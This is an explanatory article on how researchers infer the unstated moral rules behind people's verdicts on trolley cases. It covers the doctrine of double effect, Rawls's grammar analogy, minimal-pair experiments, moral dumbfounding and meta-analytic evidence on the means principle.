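# Computational models of moral judgement and the extraction of people's unstated moral rules

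## What is an unstated moral rule?

An unstated (or tacit) moral rule is a rule that supposedly produces a person's moral judgements even though the person cannot state it. People give firm verdicts on particular acts, and these verdicts form patterns, but people often cannot say what general rule they are applying. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists build computational models of moral judgement largely to explain this. Such a model is a procedure that a machine could carry out, which takes a description of what someone did and returns a verdict on whether the act was right or wrong. Much of the research on unstated rules starts from a small family of invented cases about a runaway trolley.

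### Four trolley cases

In Switch, the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. Someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the trolley is again heading for five people. Someone on a bridge over the track can push a heavy stranger onto the rails, where his body would stop the trolley, killing him but saving the five.

Most people accept turning a trolley onto one person to save five, but reject pushing one person in front of it to save five. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked thousands of website visitors for permissibility judgements, which are verdicts on whether an act is morally allowed. About nine in ten allowed the turn and about one in ten allowed the push. Most participants could not offer a justification that accounted for their answers.

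Switch and Footbridge differ in several ways at once, so they are a poor guide to the rule behind the verdicts. Pushing the man involves touching him and creates a new threat to him, whereas turning the trolley redirects an existing threat. Two further cases remove these differences. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced Loop in *The Trolley Problem* in 1985. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley will kill them unless the body of a man standing on the side track stops it. Man-in-Front has the same looping track, but a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley without him. He dies because he happens to be in the way.

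In both Loop and Man-in-Front, someone throws a switch without touching anyone, and the same number of lives are at stake. The cases differ only in whether hitting the man helps save the five. Researchers call two cases that differ in a single feature a minimal pair, and they can attribute a difference in verdict to that feature. People accept throwing the switch more often in Man-in-Front than in Loop, but the gap is much smaller than the one between Switch and Footbridge.

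### The doctrine of double effect

The rule that researchers have most often proposed to explain these verdicts is several centuries older than the trolley. The doctrine of double effect concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reprints the version that Joseph Mangan gave in 1949, on which a person may knowingly bring about the bad effect if four conditions hold together:

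1. The act is in itself good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a reason for permitting the bad effect that is grave enough in proportion to it.

Switch meets all four conditions. Turning a trolley is not wrong in itself, the person at the switch wants the five to live, the one person's death does nothing to help them survive, and five lives are a weighty reason. Footbridge fails the third condition because the collision with the stranger stops the trolley. Loop fails it too, but Man-in-Front passes.

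The third condition contains a simpler idea, the means principle, which is that harm used as a means is worse than equal harm caused as a side effect. This comparison alone doesn't determine whether an act is permissible. Someone could accept it and still approve of the push if the trolley threatened five thousand people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the full doctrine combines a general prohibition on causing death instrumentally with a special permission to cause it incidentally, and traditional Catholic applications treat the prohibition as absolute. Loop and Man-in-Front involve the same kind of act and the same balance of lives, so a difference in how people judge them is evidence for the means principle but doesn't test the rest of the doctrine.

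Philosophers usually trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of self-defence (PhilPapers, *The Doctrine of Double Effect*). Aquinas argued that a man who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life, and not to cause the attacker's death. In *Reevaluating Double Effect*, Rovie (2006) follows the idea through later Catholic theologians to Jean-Pierre Gury, who applied it across the whole of moral theology in the mid-nineteenth century. Rovie argues that the current doctrine is quite different from Aquinas's.

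The doctrine of double effect owes much of its revival outside Catholic thought to Philippa Foot, who ended up rejecting it. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer away from five men towards one, with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. Most of us think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled by the idea of the judge ordering the execution. The doctrine accounts for this because the driver merely foresees a death, while the judge needs one to save the hostages. Foot observed that if the man on the track survived, the driver would not go on to kill him, whereas if the hanging failed, the judge would have to make sure the victim died some other way.

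Foot also raised a difficulty for anyone trying to write the rule down. In one example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, trapping explorers who have a stick of dynamite. If they blew him up, they might claim that they intended only to clear the exit and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this claim ridiculous, but she saw no easy way to say how closely an effect must be connected to a person's aim to count as part of it. Footbridge raises the same difficulty, because the plan requires the stranger's body to stop the trolley but does not strictly require his death. The legal scholar John Mikhail resolves it by drawing on the law's ban on intentional battery, under which the blow itself is the relevant harm.

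Foot set that difficulty aside and gave up the doctrine for another reason. She thought the verdicts depended instead on the distinction between the negative duty not to injure people and the weaker positive duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge would have to injure someone to help others. Foot could therefore reach the same two verdicts without referring to intention.

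A small change to the story creates a problem for Foot's proposal. In two cases that Thomson published in 1976, the person who can turn the trolley is the driver in one and a passenger in the other. A driver who does nothing kills the five, whereas a passenger lets them die. The passenger must therefore choose, like the judge, between injuring one person and failing to help five, and Foot regarded such choices as open to dispute. Yet nearly everyone in the 2007 experiment accepted turning the trolley in a version of Switch about a passenger.

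### Rawls's comparison with grammar

The usual reason for supposing that people have moral rules they cannot state is that they already have many such rules for grammar. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared the sense of justice with a native speaker's sense of grammar. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) reprints and develops the passage. Speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from an ill-formed one, but linguists who try to state principles that draw the same line need constructions that "far outrun the ad hoc precepts of our explicit grammatical knowledge". Rawls saw no reason to expect moral judgement to be simpler, or common-sense maxims to describe it.

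English contractions illustrate what he meant. English speakers say both "Frank is foolish" and "Frank's foolish". They also say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is", but not "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". According to Hauser, Young and Cushman, the rule is roughly that another word must follow the shortened "is". Nobody teaches children this rule and young children do not break it, yet few adults could state it. A person who accepts Switch, rejects Footbridge and cannot say why may also be following a rule they cannot state.

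Rawls's comparison introduced three working ideas. One is that the evidence should be considered judgements, meaning those made under conditions that favour the use of one's moral capacity, free of haste, bias and self-interest. A mother's judgement about Switch would not qualify if her own child were on the side track. Experimenters can only approximate these conditions. In the 2007 study, Hauser and colleagues used invented characters whom no participant could know, and excluded anyone who answered a case in under four seconds or approved of a death when a harmless alternative was available.

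Linguists also separate competence, the rules a mind contains, from performance, which is what people do when fatigue, distraction or wording interferes. A speaker who gets lost partway through a sentence still knows English grammar. Likewise, a participant who skims Footbridge and thinks the stranger jumped may approve even if he has a rule against pushing. The distinction is easy to abuse, because a theorist could defend any rule by attributing every answer that contradicts it to performance. Attributing an answer to performance is safe only when there is an independent reason to expect a mistake, such as a failed comprehension question.

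Researchers disagree about where competence ends and performance begins. Hauser and colleagues set out two theories in 2008. On the stronger one, people reach a moral judgement by unconsciously analysing causes and intentions, and emotion follows from the judgement as part of performance. If so, damage to the brain's emotional circuits should disturb how people behave but leave their moral judgements normal. If emotion helps to produce the judgement, the damage should change the judgements as well.

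A set of rules has descriptive adequacy if it yields the judgements people actually make. "Always save the greater number" fits people's judgements in Switch but not Footbridge, while "Never do anything that kills" does the reverse. The doctrine of double effect fits both. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) makes descriptive adequacy the first step of the inquiry, which is to identify a class of considered judgements and find rules from which they can be derived. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, Ron Mallon's commentary on the 2008 essay, accepts that the research is worth pursuing even if the analogy with language turns out to be weak.

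### Fitting a rule and following it

Saying that people's judgements "follow" the doctrine of double effect can mean that the rule fits the judgements, so that anyone who applied it would give the same answers; that the rule produces them, because something in the mind works through its conditions; or that the rule is correct and people are right to judge as they do. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Foot shared people's verdicts on the driver and the judge but denied that the doctrine justified them. And if people turned out to reject Footbridge only because they recoil from touching the victim, a rule against touching would produce the judgement, though few philosophers would defend it as a reason for letting four more people die.

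Researchers sometimes fail to distinguish a rule that fits people's verdicts from one that produces them. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) kept the two separate: they used "principle" for any single factor that consistently shifts verdicts when it varies, and assumed nothing about the psychological mechanism behind the shift. A year later, Hauser and colleagues concluded from the difference in verdicts between the Loop and Man-in-Front cases that their subjects, as a group, "make use of" the principle of double effect. This is a claim about what produces the verdicts, but the difference alone supports only the claim that the principle fits them.

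The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between rules that fit people's speech and rules that guide it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The books contain different rules but count exactly the same sentences as correct, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech, but each set guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Otherwise, English speakers obey their grammar only in the sense in which falling bodies obey the law of gravity. On this view, an unstated moral rule could fit people's judgements but never guide them. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that there is an intermediate case, in which people follow a rule they cannot articulate.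 The search for unstated moral rules depends on this intermediate case existing.

Rival rules for the trolley cases are easy to construct. Each rule below allows an act that saves more lives than it takes, with one restriction. The means principle, treated as a strict ban, forbids killing someone as a means. A contact rule forbids killing by laying hands on the victim. A new-threat rule allows people to redirect a danger but not to create one. An absent-victim rule forbids killing someone if the plan would have failed had he not been there. The table adds two cases that appear, with Thomson's driver and passenger, in the *Glossary* of a lecture course on moral psychology. In Surgeon, a doctor kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. In Trapdoor, a switch opens the floor of the footbridge and drops the man in front of the trolley.

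| Case | Means ban | Contact rule | New-threat rule | Absent-victim rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| Footbridge | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Surgeon | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Man-in-Front | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| Trapdoor | forbids | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Loop | forbids | allows | allows | forbids |

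The first four cases do not distinguish the rules. Trapdoor separates the contact rule from the others, and Loop separates the new-threat rule from the means ban. People split fairly evenly over Loop, so neither a flat ban nor a flat permission describes their judgements well. The means ban and the absent-victim rule still agree on all six cases, although the first depends on what the agent intends and the second only on what would have happened. They would disagree if the woman at the switch in Loop wrongly believed that the side track was a dead end. The means ban would allow the turn because she would not intend to use the man, but the absent-victim rule would forbid it because only his body would in fact save the five.

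Verdicts on more cases will not always show which moral rule a person uses. Quine's two grammars agree on every possible sentence, and two moral rules could likewise agree on every possible act but involve different mental steps. Quine did not think the question hopeless, but he asked for evidence beyond speakers' verdicts, such as which inferences they will accept. He warned that asking speakers directly which analysis is the real one is circular, since the linguist does not yet know what the question means. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says the prevailing view is that Chomsky met these objections, but argues that he did not.

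### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls also introduced reflective equilibrium, a method that looks descriptive but aims to justify moral claims. A person gathers considered judgements, looks for principles that would yield them, and then adjusts both until they cohere. Mikhail points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that the idea came from Nelson Goodman's account of how to justify principles of inductive inference. In Goodman's account, we amend a rule if it licenses an inference we will not accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we will not amend.

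Someone who only wants to describe a person's unstated rule may set aside a judgement as a performance error, but he may not correct it because it conflicts with a principle he likes. Suppose a woman accepts turning the trolley in Loop but rejects pushing the man in Footbridge. She then reads about the means principle, notices that both plans use a man's body, and changes her answer on Loop. This may well be progress as an exercise in reflective equilibrium, but her new answer is nearly useless as evidence about the rule she had before, because she can now state a principle and it guides her in Quine's full sense.

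Hauser, Young and Cushman suggest that morality may differ from language because people who learn a moral principle may start to reason with it, whereas even distinguished linguists do not use their knowledge of abstract syntax when they speak. A researcher looking for the unstated rule therefore has to collect verdicts before explaining any principle to the participants, and has reason to be wary of the intuitions of philosophers, who often had a principle in mind when they devised the cases.

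## How do researchers find rules that people cannot state?

In the late 1990s John Mikhail and his colleagues Sorrentino and Spelke asked forty people about Switch and Footbridge. The lecture slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (University of Pennsylvania Law School, 2017) report the result. Far more people favoured turning the trolley than pushing the man, and the gap was much too large to put down to chance. Some participants were baffled by their own answers. One wrote, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario," noting that the end result was the same. Another called the reaction intuitive and "not logically justifiable". A third thought it amazing "that I would not throw a person but would throw a switch".

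If people like these are following a rule, asking them for it will not reveal it. Researchers therefore work backwards from the verdicts:

1. Collect verdicts on a range of cases.
2. Guess which feature of the cases makes the difference.
3. Write a minimal pair, in which only that feature changes.
4. Compare the verdicts. If people consistently judge one story more harshly, the feature matters to them.
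5. Ask people who judged the two stories differently to explain why, and check whether their reason would yield their verdicts.

Suppose a woman says that, to save five people, it is acceptable to turn a runaway trolley onto one person but wrong to push someone in front of it. Her stated reason is that killing is always wrong. That does not explain her answers, because it would also forbid turning the trolley. Researchers usually rely on this kind of mismatch as evidence that a rule is unstated.

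It is hard to write a pair of cases that differ in only one feature. Switch and Footbridge differ in more than one, which makes them a confounded pair. A rule against using people and a rule against touching them both predict what Mikhail's participants said, and testing four thousand participants instead of forty would not help separate the two rules.

### Taking Footbridge apart

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles, aiming to vary one feature at a time. The action principle is that harm caused by acting is worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. The contact principle is that harm caused by touching the victim is worse than equal harm caused without touching the victim. The third, which they called the intention principle, is the same as the means principle.

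Four of their stories show how the pairs work. In each, a runaway boxcar threatens five people.

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow the boxcar.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, for the same purpose.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but leaves it alone so that the body will slow the boxcar.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it there.

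Frank and Evan differ in physical contact, Evan and Jeff in whether they act, and Evan and Dennis in whether the man's death is a means. Even the last pair differs in a second way, because Dennis steers the boxcar away from the five and Evan leaves it on course. Someone who cares about redirecting threats could therefore also judge those two cases differently. Five other pairs that tested the means distinction with different stories gave results in the same direction.

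The 332 participants were visitors to a Harvard website, the Moral Sense Test. Their average age was 37, and a quarter had taken a formal course in moral philosophy. Each rated 30 test stories, plus two control stories that caught careless readers, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The test stories made up 18 pairs, six for each principle. The average ratings differed reliably in the predicted direction in every pair except one, which tested the contact principle. Most of the differences were small, with an average of less than one point in 15 pairs.

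Participants then explained why they had rated the two stories in a pair differently, for up to five pairs. They saw the stories side by side, with a reminder of which act they had rated more permissible. Cushman and colleagues discarded 65 explanations, mostly because of misunderstandings, and coded the other 526. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the person's ratings, whether or not it was the difference the researchers had in mind. An explanation could fit more than one category.

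| Explanation | Action pairs | Means pairs | Contact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit the answers | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Was unsure how to justify the answers | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

These are percentages of explanations, not of people. They show that participants could generally cite action, could often cite contact, and mostly could not cite the means principle. The small gaps in some means pairs might have contributed to this result, since it is hard to explain a difference one barely felt. But after Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of each pair's gap, the three principles still differed in how often participants could cite them.

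People who noticed that physical contact had influenced their judgements often rejected it as a principle. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive." People are unlikely to reason from a principle and then reject it minutes later, so Cushman and colleagues think these people judged by intuition and worked out the principle only when they had to explain themselves. People who cited the action principle and endorsed it may have done the same, so the researchers consider their method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming that it occurred.

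A later brain-imaging experiment, which Cushman and Greene describe in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, supports this caution. Researchers measured activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that people use when they deliberately apply abstract rules. If people consciously apply a rule that excuses harmful omissions, those who excuse them most should show the most activity there, but the activity was greatest in those who condemned them. Apparently it takes deliberate effort to treat a harmful omission as seriously as a harmful act, and the action principle, which most people can state, describes what they do without that effort.

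### Thousands of verdicts, hundreds of reasons

The larger experiment by Hauser and colleagues ran on the same website from September 2003 to January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, though most came from English-speaking countries. For their main comparison, the researchers used only the first story each person read, so that one story could not affect the answer to another. The gap between Switch (89 per cent approval) and Footbridge (11 per cent) appeared in all 36 groups large enough to test, defined by traits such as age, religion, schooling and nationality. Exposure to moral philosophy made almost no difference to the verdicts. This is some evidence against the idea that people reason consciously from principles, since philosophy students have encountered more principles.

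The researchers then coded explanations from 597 people who had allowed the turn and forbidden the push. They again set a low bar, counting an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories and gave it as the reason for the judgement. "Pushing is more personal" would pass. Insufficient explanations included appeals to gut feeling and those that cited the numbers saved in one case and the wrongness of killing in the other without reconciling the two. After setting aside 267 explanations that were blank or relied on added assumptions, the researchers found that 30 per cent of the remaining 330 were sufficient. The figure was 41 per cent for people who had read some moral philosophy and 27 per cent for everyone else.

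Loop and Man-in-Front make a fairer test because they are a minimal pair. Few people judged them differently in a single sitting, so Hauser and colleagues contacted participants who had seen one of the stories and showed them the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of these participants, 68 judged the two stories differently. The coders set aside 45 of their explanations and rated only 3 of the other 23 as sufficient.

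That sets aside many explanations, and some of the added assumptions would be good reasons for anyone who believed them. For example, a person who doubts that a man's body can stop a train has a good reason to forbid pushing him. If all 267 people set aside in the Switch and Footbridge comparison had judged on such grounds, about 61 per cent of the full 597 would have had an adequate reason.

Hauser and colleagues suspect instead that people invent these assumptions because they cannot explain their answers. The 2006 experiment gives this idea some support. People added facts or claimed to have clicked the wrong button after 9 per cent of their judgements on means and contact pairs, but after only 5 per cent on action pairs. Honest mistakes should have been equally common in all three kinds of pair, especially as some stories appeared in more than one kind.

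The coding may also have been too strict because it counted only the reasons that people volunteered in writing on a website. Some might have recognised the means principle if they had seen it in a list. Hauser and colleagues reply that nobody hurried the participants, and that picking a principle from a list may show only that a person can spot one that fits.

### Moral dumbfounding

Psychologists have long argued about whether people who agree with a reason had it all along. The argument concerns moral dumbfounding, in which someone maintains a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it. Jonathan Haidt made the idea famous, and it was first reported in Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, undergraduates at the University of Virginia heard stories, including one about cannibalism and one about incest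 between a brother and sister. Haidt's team expected them to condemn both acts but be unable to say why. The siblings in the incest story are adults who use two forms of contraception, keep the matter secret and come to no harm. An interviewer challenged every reason the students offered. At the start 20 per cent thought the incest was acceptable, and by the end only 32 per cent did.

Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards. If so, the reasons people give are poor evidence of the rules they follow, even rules they state with confidence. Cushman and colleagues point out, however, that the students could state the rule behind their verdict, that siblings should not have sex, but could not justify it. Similarly, someone who knows that he judges harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions may be unable to say why acts are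 worse. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because participants need only name the difference between the two cases that led to their different verdicts.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students did have reasons and that the interviewer had ruled them out. They first asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was 25. They then interviewed 28 other students in Haidt's manner. Of the 21 who disapproved of the act, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said afterwards that they did not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to answer as if the story's assurances were true, or had assumed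 they were supposed to.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they believed the act was harmless, thought that harmless breaches of a moral norm were acceptable, and still condemned this one. One student in 53 met all three criteria.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) objected that people may endorse a reason without having based their judgement on it. Their best evidence comes from the 125 participants, in a sample of 502, who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did. Of these, 66 still endorsed one of the reasons for condemning it, so that reason did not produce their verdict. McHugh and colleagues therefore excluded people only if they had both endorsed a reason and volunteered it in their own words. Of the 294 who remained, 18 per cent said that the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason.

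McHugh and colleagues also tried a stricter test, asking participants whether boxing and contact sports were wrong, reasoning that anyone who judges by harm should condemn these too. This seems too strict, because a person can object to harm within a family without objecting to risks that boxers accept. The researchers acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

Philosophers can also adopt a principle after reaching the verdicts it is supposed to explain. Cushman and Greene report that people with graduate degrees in philosophy were about 30 per cent more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they read a switch case before a push case rather than after it.

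People can be dumbfounded about pushing a man to his death as well as about taboos. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave a version of Footbridge to participants in China, in India and in a mainly Middle Eastern and North African sample. Between 19 and 26 per cent said that pushing was wrong but that they could not think of a reason, and about half said they had one. These participants were explaining a single verdict, and "it is wrong to kill" is enough to explain it. Many of them might still have struggled to say why pushing a man is worse than turning a trolley onto him.

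### Is there a rule at all?

Even if people cannot explain their verdicts, they may not be following an unstated rule. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn by habit to class some acts as wrong. For example, when incest comes up, someone calls it wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and changes the subject. A person who learns this way is sure that incest is wrong but has had little occasion to learn a reason.

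This explanation fits taboos better than trolley problems. Few people grow up hearing others condemn someone for using a lever to drop a man off a footbridge, so the habit would have to extend to new cases that resemble familiar ones. Researchers would then need to work out which resemblances matter, which is much the same task as finding the rule.

Another possibility is that the verdicts come from general ways of thinking that are not specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many patterns in moral judgement come from how people ordinarily decide what someone caused and intended. Cushman and Greene give the example of bowling. John rolls a ball towards some pins, while Jane stands by and lets a ball roll towards them. People tend to see John as more of a cause, and as having intended the result more, although nothing moral is at stake. If a child stood in place of the pins,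 John would seem worse than Jane. Someone whose only moral rule was that it is wrong to cause harm on purpose would therefore judge in line with the action principle without having it as a separate rule.

The means principle could arise in the same way, if people see harm that serves a plan as more intentional than harm that merely accompanies it. Cushman (2014) notes that most psychological theories treat the doctrine of double effect as an accidental by-product of how the mind is built.

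Researchers can use other kinds of judgement to help tell a by-product from a stored moral rule. People give more weight to who caused a harm when they judge how much punishment someone deserves than when they judge how wrong the act was. If the action principle comes partly from judgements about causes, the gap between acts and omissions should therefore be wider for punishment than for wrongness. Cushman and Greene report this pattern.

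## Do people's judgements follow the doctrine of double effect?

People judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect predicts. But the difference is large mainly when causing the harm also involves touching the victim. Without physical contact, it is so small that it has gone undetected in some experiments.

### What 101 studies show together

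The fullest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Feltz and May (2017), *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, which pooled the results of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. Each study compared verdicts on a bad outcome brought about as a means with verdicts on one brought about as a side effect. Feltz and May included only judgements about what someone should do, such as whether an act is wrong or permissible. They left out judgements of blame and punishment, which earlier research suggested work differently.

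In 31 of the studies, the same people rated both means cases and side-effect cases on a scale. In another 40, different people rated each kind. In the remaining 30, people gave yes/no verdicts. Feltz and May analysed the three groups separately, then split each group by whether the means case involved personal contact, such as pushing, that the side-effect case lacked.

| Type of study | Measure | With contact | Without contact |
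|---|---|---|---|
| Same people rate both cases | Standardised difference | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rate each case | Standardised difference | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes/no verdicts | Odds ratio | about 7 | 2.18 |

A standardised difference of 1 means that the average ratings are one standard deviation apart. Suppose we pick at random one person who rated a means case and one who rated a side-effect case. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first person will be the harsher judge about 76 per cent of the time when the difference is 0.99, about 61 per cent when it is 0.41, and 50 per cent when there is no difference. The odds ratio compares the odds that people allow the side-effect case with the odds that they allow the means case, so 1 means no difference.

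The odds ratio of "about 7" in the table corrects an apparent misprint. The archived manuscript gives the log odds ratio as 2.97, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 19.48 but lies outside the manuscript's own 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. The interval and the test statistic both fit a value of 1.97, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7.

Even the corrected figure doesn't measure the means principle alone, because studies with contact typically compare cases like Footbridge and Switch, which are confounded. The results without contact are a better guide to the means principle. All three are above zero, though not by a wide margin. The interval is 0.05 to 0.42 for people who rated both cases and 0.02 to 0.80 for separate groups.

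Feltz and May found no sign that researchers had published only the positive results. But the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. Among studies that compared separate groups' ratings on a scale, effect sizes ranged from −0.87, where people judged the side effect more harshly, to 2.52. Contact explains some of this spread but leaves much of it unexplained.

### Loop and Man-in-Front

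Loop and Man-in-Front are the best-known pair of trolley cases that separates means from side effects without adding contact. Feltz and May's 2017 meta-analysis lists four studies that asked for yes/no verdicts on both. Mikhail's early work and the 2007 experiment by Hauser and colleagues found that people judged the two cases differently, while Aaron Zimmerman (2013) and May, in unpublished work, found no difference. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), part of a large project to replicate well-known psychology experiments, repeated the 2007 experiment with 7,923 people.

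| Study | Allow Loop | Allow Man-in-Front |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |
| Klein and colleagues | 53% | 64% |

The first four rows make the means principle look unreliable, because two studies found a gap of about 15 points and the other two found none. Approval of Loop also varies by 41 points across studies, so differences in the participants or in the story's wording apparently mattered more than whether the man's body was used as a means.

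The gaps may be missing because people tend to call a bad side effect intentional, even when the agent did not want it. They might therefore treat the death in Man-in-Front as part of the plan. Feltz and May reject this explanation because it predicts that people would condemn both acts, whereas Zimmerman's and May's participants mostly approved of both.

A likelier explanation is that the studies were too small. One of May's unpublished studies in the meta-analysis has a log odds ratio of exactly zero, but its interval runs from −0.95 to 0.95. The 2007 experiment's result of 0.70 falls well inside that range, so the null result does not contradict it. The replication by Klein and colleagues was large enough to settle whether there is a gap, and it found one of 11 points. The gap was about the same size whether or not people already knew this kind of problem.

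The same project repeated the comparison between Switch and Footbridge with 6,842 people. It found that 71 per cent allowed turning the trolley and 17 per cent allowed pushing the man. That 54-point gap is about five times the gap between Man-in-Front and Loop, so the means principle is probably a minor part of why Footbridge seems so much worse than Switch.

The full doctrine allows Switch and Man-in-Front and forbids Footbridge and Loop. It would agree with 71 per cent of the replication's individual verdicts on Switch, 83 per cent on Footbridge and 64 per cent on Man-in-Front, but only 47 per cent on Loop. A cruder rule that forbids killing people through physical contact would do equally well on the first three cases and slightly better on Loop, at 53 per cent. But the contact rule can't explain why some people judge Loop and Man-in-Front differently.

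The replication does not show exactly how many people make this distinction, because different people judged each story. Given the 11-point gap, at least 11 per cent would have allowed Man-in-Front and forbidden Loop if everyone had judged both, but the figure could be as high as 47 per cent if many others had judged the opposite way. The lower end is more plausible, since Hauser and colleagues found that few people judged the two cases differently in one sitting.

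### Rival explanations

An explanation of the means effect has to account for why the effect is large with contact and small without it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations that do not involve a rule about means.

Joshua Greene and colleagues argued in 2009 that people's judgements depend on whether the agent's own physical effort acts on the victim, which they called personal force. Someone who shoves a man with a pole uses personal force without touching him. Greene's team found that force and means interact, with people objecting most when the agent uses force and the plan requires the victim's death. In Feltz and May's analysis, the standardised difference is 0.58 for the comparison from Greene's experiments that involved contact and −0.02 for the one that did not. On Greene's account, people should judge Loop and Man-in-Front alike, because in both cases the agent only throws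 a switch.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments in 45 countries. Participants rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 9. In Western countries, personal force lowered the average rating by 0.59 points. Using someone as a means lowered ratings there by 1.23 points more when the agent also used force, an interaction Greene had found too.

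But Bago and colleagues also compared Switch with Trapdoor, in which a switch drops the man off the footbridge and into the trolley's path. They found strong evidence in every group of countries that people judged the two cases differently. Neither case involves personal force, so personal force cannot be the whole explanation. The result doesn't establish the means principle, because Trapdoor also creates a new threat to the man.

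Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich proposed in 2007 that people focus on whatever the agent acts on. As Cushman and Young describe the idea, an agent who uses a person as a means usually acts on the victim, whereas an agent who harms a person as a side effect usually acts on the thing that does the harm. This would explain why people judge Switch, where the agent redirects a trolley, differently from Trapdoor, where the agent drops a man. The proposal also predicts no difference between Loop and Man-in-Front, since the agent redirects a trolley in both.

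Alternatively, people may recoil from acts that resemble ordinary violence. On one version, they learn this aversion from experience, because shoving and hitting usually hurt someone, and these acts come to feel wrong even on the rare occasion when they would save lives. On Greene's version, people evolved an emotional alarm that responds to typical violent acts. Both versions can explain the reaction to Footbridge, but neither explains why Loop should seem worse than Man-in-Front, since both cases involve throwing a railway switch, which does not resemble an assault.

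Cushman and Young tested their own suggestion that the means effect comes from ordinary judgements of intention. Because moral disapproval itself makes people more likely to say that an outcome was intended, they rewrote their life-and-death stories with trivial stakes. In one, a driver hurrying to the theatre knocks a rock, rather than a climber, off a cliff. Twenty people read these versions and saw nothing wrong in any of them. In all six pairs, they still rated the outcome as more intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect, by an average of more than a point on a seven-point scale. They did not think that the agent had caused the outcome any more when it was a means.

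This is good evidence that people see means as more intended than side effects even when morality is not at issue, though 20 people is a small sample. That tendency could lead them to judge Loop more harshly than Man-in-Front.

In a second experiment, Cushman and Young asked 500 people about plainly selfish acts. In one story, a burglar escapes from a policeman by knocking over a barrel. In the means version, the barrel hits a bystander and the policeman has to stop and help. In the side-effect version, the policeman has to dive out of the way and the barrel also hits a bystander. The researchers changed some stories so that the attempt failed and others so that the harm was an accident. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, people rated attempts to use someone as a means at 5.34 and attempts with harm as a side effect at 4.67. For accidents, the difference disappeared.

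Cushman and Young take this as a sign that judgements of intention produce the means effect. But a dedicated moral rule against using people as a means would produce the same pattern, because it would not apply to a harm that the agent did not foresee and so could not have planned. The experiment with trivial stakes is therefore stronger evidence for their explanation.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for two pairs of cases that involve no contact.

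| Explanation | Is Trapdoor worse than Switch? | Is Loop worse than Man-in-Front? |
|---|---|---|
| Means principle | Yes | Yes |
| Personal force | No | No |
| What the agent acts on | Yes | No |
| Aversion to typical violence | Little or no difference | No |
| Ordinary judgements of intention | Yes | Yes |
| Observed result | Yes | Yes, slightly |

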